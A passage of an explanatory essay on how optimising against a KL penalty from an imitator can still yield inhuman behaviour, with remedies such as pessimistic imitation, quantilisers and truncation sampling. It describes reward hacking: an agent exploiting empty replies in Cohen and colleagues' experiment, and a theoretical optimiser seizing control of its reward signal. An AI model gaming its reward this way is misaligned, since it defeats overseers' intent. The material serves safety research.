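Let ξ be the imitator, U the utility function that the optimiser maximises, and h the history so far. Suppose that an event E has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy π exceeds v and satisfies

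D(π‖ξ) < Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d.

The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and a few instructions, and is the same for every utility function and event. The divergence is the total over the rest of the run. The paper states a looser limit, Δ/ln 2, but its proof gives the limit above.

In words, whenever something new and easy to describe happens, a policy can get close to the maximum utility at a limited total cost, however the demonstrators would have behaved. If Δ is 30 bits, the limit is 21 nats. The proof has four steps:

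1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change this ratio.
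4. Do the same for every program. When E happens, the reward-seeking versions together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior probability. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ ln 2.

An optimiser with a fixed KL budget can copy the imitator exactly until such an event, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it to switch. The best policy within the budget achieves at least as much utility as the one in the proof. So if every policy with nearly maximal utility is harmful, for instance because reaching the maximum requires taking control of the reward signal, then the best permitted policy is harmful too. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work to support that premise, but the theorem does not prove it.

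Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute exactly, and d depends on the programming language. If a working search procedure took 1,000 bits to write, the limit would be 693 nats, far above many practical budgets. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the learner is unrealistic, but argue that a problem with perfectly careful, open-minded prediction is a warning about systems that more closely approximate such prediction.

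### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time.

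Their proof uses the event "step number T has arrived", which is about as complex as the number T. Enormous numbers can have short descriptions, as 10¹⁰⁰ does, and there are always larger ones that do. The proof does not show that such an event will happen soon, so a particular run may end first. Cohen and colleagues give the practical example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

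### Whether a different penalty would help

Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem, because a policy that copies the imitator is at zero distance from it by any measure. Some measures are worse than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an optimiser could take the two-toll route on one trip in a hundred even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of a driver who never takes it. Any finite limit on KL divergence from that copy would rule the route out.

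Other measures, such as the chi-squared penalty from preference optimisation, penalise amplification more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds that, in five test environments, this penalty often prevents reward hacking better than a KL penalty. It also finds that penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there works better than penalising changes in the action probabilities alone.

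### The empty-reply experiment

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, without instruction training, wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

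The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more rewards before the conversation ends. The agent with a 20-nat budget used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agent's budget was too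 small for that switch, and it produced empty replies less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
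| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern certain if the reference policy gives it a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's divergence from real teachers was larger than its divergence from Mixtral. They did not measure the divergence from real teachers, and could not have done so directly.

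The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the total divergence budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies still stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. Developers can only estimate it, because computing it exactly is intractable for language models (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*).

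The experiment supports one step of the theory, that an optimiser incurs only a small penalty for redirecting an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would be unlikely to follow. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also did not vary the amount of training data or involve waiting for an unprecedented event. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner, although its training minimises the same divergence. The only harm was that the teacher became unhelpful.

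### Taking the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a remedy. Its imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, instead of averaging over the models. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

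To decide which models are plausible, rank them by posterior probability. Keep a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. Writing M for the models that remain,

p_α(a) = min over ν in M of ν(a), and the probability of asking is 1 − Σ_a p_α(a).

Suppose two models of the toll driver remain, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

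| | Toll-free | One toll | Two tolls | Ask the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.9) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Model B (0.1) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.78 | 0.205 | 0.015 | – |
| Lowest probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the reference policy is the Bayesian average, taking the two-toll route on a trip uses 4.2 nats of the optimiser's budget. If the reference policy uses the lowest probabilities across the models instead, no finite budget allows that route. Any α above 0.1 would exclude model B, and the imitator would then follow model A and never ask for help, even if B were correct.

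If the true model is in M, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. D(π‖p_α) is therefore at least as large as D(π‖demonstrator), so an upper limit on the first also limits the second. The true model stays in M throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. If w is one in a million, α would have to be one in 100 million for this bound to be 99 per cent.

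The optimiser must also be allowed not to act, since every action may have zero probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it should then ask a person, and that giving unfinished runs zero utility would encourage it to act whenever its KL budget allows.

### How often the imitator asks

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

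expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum runs over an unlimited future, so requests must become rarer, but they need not stop. For example, θₜ = 1/√t has a finite sum of cubes, yet it leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and requests continue forever.

They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each restaurant has four yes-or-no features, such as having a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible models. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times and no client left. About three eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help on about 4 per cent of those steps.

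In this example, the formula allows a sum of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it is almost no help in predicting how many requests to expect. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard its steep dependence on α and w as a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest having the demonstrator make every decision at first, which would often raise the true model's probability before the imitator takes over.

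Their theory also assumes that the true model is among the candidates, an assumption they call infeasible in many settings. But it allows environments that never restart, so it covers cases in which a single mistake could be permanent.

### What the remedy costs

The exact method needs a posterior over an enormous set of models, and nobody has a tractable version for large language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy. The method also needs a person available to answer, and its limit on inhuman behaviour may exclude useful solutions that no person would have found.

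Readers disagreed about that last drawback in replies to a forum post about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues. One argued that if rewards can be extrapolated to a new situation, normal behaviour probably can be too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, because someone could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves. If the second reader is right, staying within plausible human behaviour sacrifices more benefit as systems become more capable.

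Pessimism can also remove the alternatives that later training needs. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead recommends training robot policies on the posterior over the demonstrator's behaviour, so that reinforcement learning has more alternatives to try. Its uniform prior, applied to the toll driver's ten trips, gives the add-one model, which assigns 8 per cent to the two-toll route. Keeping that probability is useful if the later reward is right, but a wrong reward makes it dangerous.

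### Practical ways to ask for help or add caution

An ensemble can stand in for the set of plausible models. In EnsembleDAgger, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes it, several policies each propose an action. The robot takes the average of these actions only if the proposals are close together and the average is close to the expert's action. Otherwise it takes the expert's action. In this version the expert has to supply an action at every step, so the method saves no supervision during training. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend ensembles where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities. Some ensembles of reward models don't cover them, because their members share the same errors.

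An agent can also avoid computing a posterior by asking for help whenever a situation is unlike earlier ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a problem that ordinary trial and error cannot solve, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states, though less reliably when the states are less similar.

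They prove that both the number of requests and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps T. The agent therefore becomes self-sufficient, even if some errors are permanent and it never sees the same state twice. But the bound on the total shortfall grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it does not imply that the agent will do better than the mentor.

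Caution can be built into the reward instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the estimated reward of answers that are atypical for the language model, before a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers. This works only if the deduction is small for typical answers and, for atypical ones, large enough to cancel the overestimate. A simple, repetitive pattern might still count as typical because it is easy for a model to continue. One of the forum replies suggests checking behaviour at several scales, for instance by comparing summaries as well as individual tokens, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

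### Quantilisation

Another approach limits how many times more likely any action can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the quantiliser, Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent with this limit. The motivating example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nothing in its goal forbids one.

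A q-quantiliser ranks the demonstrator's actions by the stated reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what remains. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the demonstrations (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). In the add-one model of the toll driver, with routes ranked by speed and q = 0.2, the probability of the two-toll route, which is the fastest, rises from 7.7 to 38 per cent. The one-toll route gets the other 62 per cent.

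A quantiliser can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q, but a KL budget sets no such fixed limit. Suppose a harmful outcome has a probability of one in a million under the demonstrator's policy. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 can raise that to at most one in 100,000, and its KL divergence from the demonstrator is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An optimiser with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could raise the probability of the same outcome to 20 per cent.

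Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden costs, which the stated reward leaves out. Suppose they average at most k in the demonstrations, and no action has a hidden benefit. A q-quantiliser's average hidden cost is then at most k/q, and for a suitable q, no other strategy guarantees a better total of stated reward minus hidden cost. Carey shows that quantilisers lose this advantage under other assumptions. If hidden costs have a known limit but hidden benefits do not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

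Carey tested quantilisers on three games with misleading rewards. One game rewarded a walking robot for how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisers had better true performance than optimisers in all three games, but they were clearly better than imitation only in the walking game at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the exact method.

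*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea when the observed rewards of some states are false. Its agent visits every state, then picks at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If up to 1 per cent of states may have false rewards and rewards run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives the paper's best guarantee.

Quantilisation does not correct the imitator's mistakes. If a Bayesian imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might still follow it one time in 10,000. This limit is strong compared with a KL budget, but it weakens as q falls, and the demonstrator might never have followed the plan. Training a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

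Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, provides a similar cap without further training. An answer must appear among the N samples to be chosen, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods including this one, true quality first rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, and it gives an algorithm for finding the best strength.

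*Soft* best-of-N picks a sample at random, giving higher-scoring samples a higher probability, so a single overestimated score has less influence. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to robot policies with 75 candidate actions. The paper also finds that as N grows, selection increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high.

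## Small probabilities over long outputs and many uses

A mistake that a model makes once in a thousand steps may seem rare enough to ignore, but many systems take thousands of steps and answer millions of requests. If each step has an independent chance ε of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a probability ε = 0.001 of departing from the demonstrated behaviour, the probability of at least one departure is about 1 per cent over 10 steps, 10 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per use will appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

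The figure of 1,000 is an average, so it holds even if the events are related, but the 63 per cent figure depends on the events being independent. If one run in 1,000 went wrong at every step and all other runs were perfect, the error rate per step would still be 0.1 per cent, but only 0.1 per cent of runs would contain a mistake.

### What recovery changes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete if its accuracy per step, p, is constant, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. The model succeeds with probability s on a task of ln s / ln p steps. For a 50 per cent success rate, this is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent.

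Real models can sometimes correct their own mistakes. If a model has an error rate of 0.001 per step and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes is 0.0001 per step, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps falls from 63 to 10 per cent. Self-correction does not help with steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens in a text are nearly safe and that errors concentrate at a few key decisions. With k key tokens among n, they approximate the chance of a correct text as

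(1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and every other token has a 0.001 per cent chance. The whole text is correct 81 per cent of the time, the same as if every token had the average error rate. Arbuzov and Dong expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, so the two cases differ at greater lengths. If a text of 4,000 tokens has only 40 key tokens, it is correct 64 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if every token had the same error rate as before.

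However, *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, found that accuracy usually fell faster than a constant error rate would predict from each model's results on shorter outputs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes one reason for this. An agent that selects the wrong column of a table early on may reuse the result in every later step, so its work can be consistent but wrong throughout.

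Taking a majority vote at each step helps only if the model usually gets that step right. Three independent votes reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but raise an error rate of 60 per cent to 65 per cent. *LEAD* (2026) finds that one step that the model usually gets wrong can make a long task practically impossible, even if the model is competent at all the others.

### Cutting off the tail when sampling

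Pessimistic imitation and lowering entropy in training both reduce the probability of unwanted actions. Language model software also offers a simpler method, truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero just before sampling and rescales the rest.

The table applies four truncation rules to two sets of six tokens. In the uncertain case, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02. In the confident case, they are 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.007 and 0.003.

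| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept when uncertain | Kept when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | The k most probable | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p (nucleus), p = 0.95 | The smallest set of top tokens with total probability of at least p | 5 | 2 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Those at least a tenth as probable as the top token | 5 | 1 |
| Epsilon, 0.005 | Those with a probability above 0.005 | 6 | 5 |

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why removing tokens can improve text. Cross-entropy training pushes a model to hedge by leaving a little probability on every word. They describe the result as a mixture,

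model = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution),

and see truncation as an attempt to remove the second part.

The add-one model of the toll driver has this form, with weight 10/13 on the counted frequencies, (0.8, 0.2, 0), and 3/13 on a uniform distribution. Top-k with k = 2 removes the two-toll route and leaves (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is close to the counted frequencies. But if the driver occasionally takes that route, truncation has removed real behaviour.

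Even a small amount of smoothing matters in a long text. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being nonsense, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one nonsensical token. One such token can also lead to more. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each word from the previous four, smoothed with a uniform distribution. Once it picks a word that never followed those four in the training data, the new sequence is also unfamiliar, so the model picks the next word uniformly at random and produces gibberish.

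### What truncation gains and removes

Hewitt and colleagues compared sampling rules on GPT-2, an early family of language models. They used MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. The smallest model scored 0.59 with unrestricted sampling and 0.88 with top-p truncation. Scores differed little between truncation rules.

Top-p can exclude too many words when the model is confident. After "Donald", a larger GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 allowed no other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues' alternative, eta-sampling, removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the distribution's entropy. People judging the ends of long documents preferred it to top-p by 53 to 40 per cent. When a prompt repeated a phrase several times, the same model continued the repetition in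 47 per cent of texts with top-p and 26 per cent with eta-sampling. However, in a list of countries and capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while eta-sampling allowed other continuations.

The removed tail also contains words that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written stories, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and counted the tokens that each truncation rule would have excluded. Top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.8 per cent of them, top-k with k = 50 excluded 8.1 per cent, and an epsilon rule with a threshold of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 per cent. If exclusions were independent, top-p at 0.9 could generate less than 2 per cent of 50-token human passages, though Garcés Arias and colleagues note that exclusions can be related.

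These results limit how much smoothing can explain. Top-p at 0.9 removed about 8 per cent of the models' probability, and people chose one of the removed words about 9 per cent of the time. If most of that probability were uniform noise, people would have chosen those words much less often than the models did. But a model could give the removed words the right total probability and still divide it wrongly among them. Truncation would then improve the text but also remove good choices.

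### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures, which flatten the distribution and make unlikely tokens more common. They reported that min-p gave better quality and diversity than other rules. At a temperature of 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.4 per cent on school maths problems with min-p and 0.7 per cent with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored about 35 per cent with either rule.

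Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p. The original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues included them and compared min-p with two alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using the settings meant to produce more diverse text. Only one of the 12 tests remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also repeated the maths benchmark on more models, tuning each method the same amount, and found no consistent advantage for min-p.

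La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of thirteen open models, mostly because their responses ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. Truncation recovered most of this loss in the four of these models on which La Rosa tested it. In six models that kept their accuracy, no truncation rule clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, the range that most systems use, and the largest gain was 3.3 points.

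Each test had only 50 questions, so La Rosa cannot rule out gains of up to 9 points. The study also did not measure diversity, which is the main reason to use a high temperature. Newer rules such as *Min-k Sampling* (2026) set the cutoff from the gaps between the model's raw scores, so changing the temperature does not change which tokens remain.

### Models that produce exact zeros

Truncation leaves the trained model unchanged, so a developer can switch it off. Other methods build zeros into the model itself. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, describe both kinds of method as choosing probabilities q that maximise

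Σ q(a) z(a) − α × penalty(q),

where z(a) is the score of option a. If the penalty is minus the entropy, the solution is the softmax of z/α. As in maximum entropy IRL, the entropy's infinite slope at zero keeps every probability positive. Top-k and top-p add a rule that forbids some options. Replacing the entropy term with ½ Σ q(a)² allows zeros without such a rule, because the slope of a square is finite at zero.

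With α = 1, the solution is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced as an alternative to the softmax. It subtracts a threshold t from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

p(a) = max(z(a) − t, 0).

The threshold is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the calculation is:

1. Suppose that only the first two options remain. Their probabilities must satisfy (1 − t) + (0.5 − t) = 1, so t = 0.25.
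2. The third score is below 0.25, so leaving that option out is consistent.
3. The probabilities are 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and 0.

The softmax of the same scores is (0.55, 0.33, 0.12). A larger α makes sparsemax less selective. The third option regains non-zero probability when α exceeds 2.5, and at α = 3 the probabilities are (0.56, 0.39, 0.06).

### If the excluded action was right

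Suppose the third option is the best action. The softmax policy tries it about once in eight attempts, but the sparsemax policy never does, so it cannot learn the action's value from rewards. The sparsemax gradient with respect to that action's score is also zero, so the action stays excluded unless an update to shared network weights happens to raise its score.

Training on demonstrations can make the action's probability non-zero again, but not with ordinary log-loss, which would be infinite. Martins and Astudillo therefore designed a loss whose gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the demonstrated outcome. If a demonstration shows the third action, the loss is 1.56 and the gradient is (0.75, 0.25, −1). A full gradient step changes the scores to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which are also the new sparsemax probabilities, so one demonstration raises the third action's probability from 0 to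 50 per cent.

### Tsallis entropy in imitation learning

The quadratic penalty corresponds to a form of Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σ p²), which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) replace the usual entropy in maximum causal entropy IRL with this one. The policy must still match the demonstrator's feature averages, but it is now a sparsemax of the action values. They prove that this policy minimises the worst-case squared error of the predictions. Their proof extends the result from the toll driver example, where the two-toll route had a probability of zero, to sequences.

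For continuous actions such as motor commands, Lee and colleagues use a policy that mixes several bell curves. Sparsemax sets the weight of each curve and can make some weights exactly zero. The remaining curves still give every action a non-zero probability density, so no individual action is ruled out.

Lee and colleagues trained this policy against a classifier, as in GAIL, and compared it with a similar method that used softmax weights and the usual entropy. In a task with four goals and 300 demonstrations, both earned similar rewards, but only the Tsallis version learned to reach all four goals. On four simulated control tasks with 4 to 25 demonstrations, it generally earned more on three and about the same on the fourth. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of exact zeros, because Tsallis entropy also has a simple formula for mixtures of bell curves that directly rewards spreading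 them out. Lee and colleagues credit this formula for the result with four goals.

Exact zeros can prevent a translation model from giving an empty answer a higher probability than a good one. If each of a translation's 30 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of only 0.0012, which is lower than that of an empty answer with a probability of 0.002. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) found that in 7.5 to 31.7 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, softmax models gave the empty answer a higher probability than the translation found by a standard search. For sparsemax models, the figure was at most 0.03 per cent.

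*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) trained language models with entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax. Human judges found the text more coherent and engaging than text from top-k or top-p sampling. But evaluating the models required a modified score that can handle zero probabilities.

### Forecasting rare outputs

If a model's probabilities never reach zero, developers need to know how often its rare outputs will appear in use. A test with 1,000 requests will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability pᵢ that each test request produces the behaviour, even if it doesn't appear in the test. With one answer to each of n requests, the chance of seeing it at least once is

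1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Often, much of this risk comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably with the number of requests. They transform the ten highest probabilities from testing to −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to them, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the highest probability, p, is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. −ln p then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 requests and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

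Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Its forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed results did so 72 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase.

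Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of estimating each request's probability. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

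For example, if the toll driver takes the two-toll route once in 10,000 trips, 500 simulated trips will probably not include it. An altered model that takes it on one trip in ten will produce about 50 cases. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The altered model must give non-zero probability to every harmful answer that the original can produce, or the estimate will miss some of the risk.

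Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. An automated judge classified the answers, and its errors also accumulate over many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of sets of 10,000 harmless answers.

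Behaviour that training has made rare can still become likely in some contexts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that requests after deployment resemble those used in testing, so they can fail if people adapt their requests to the model or start using it for new purposes.
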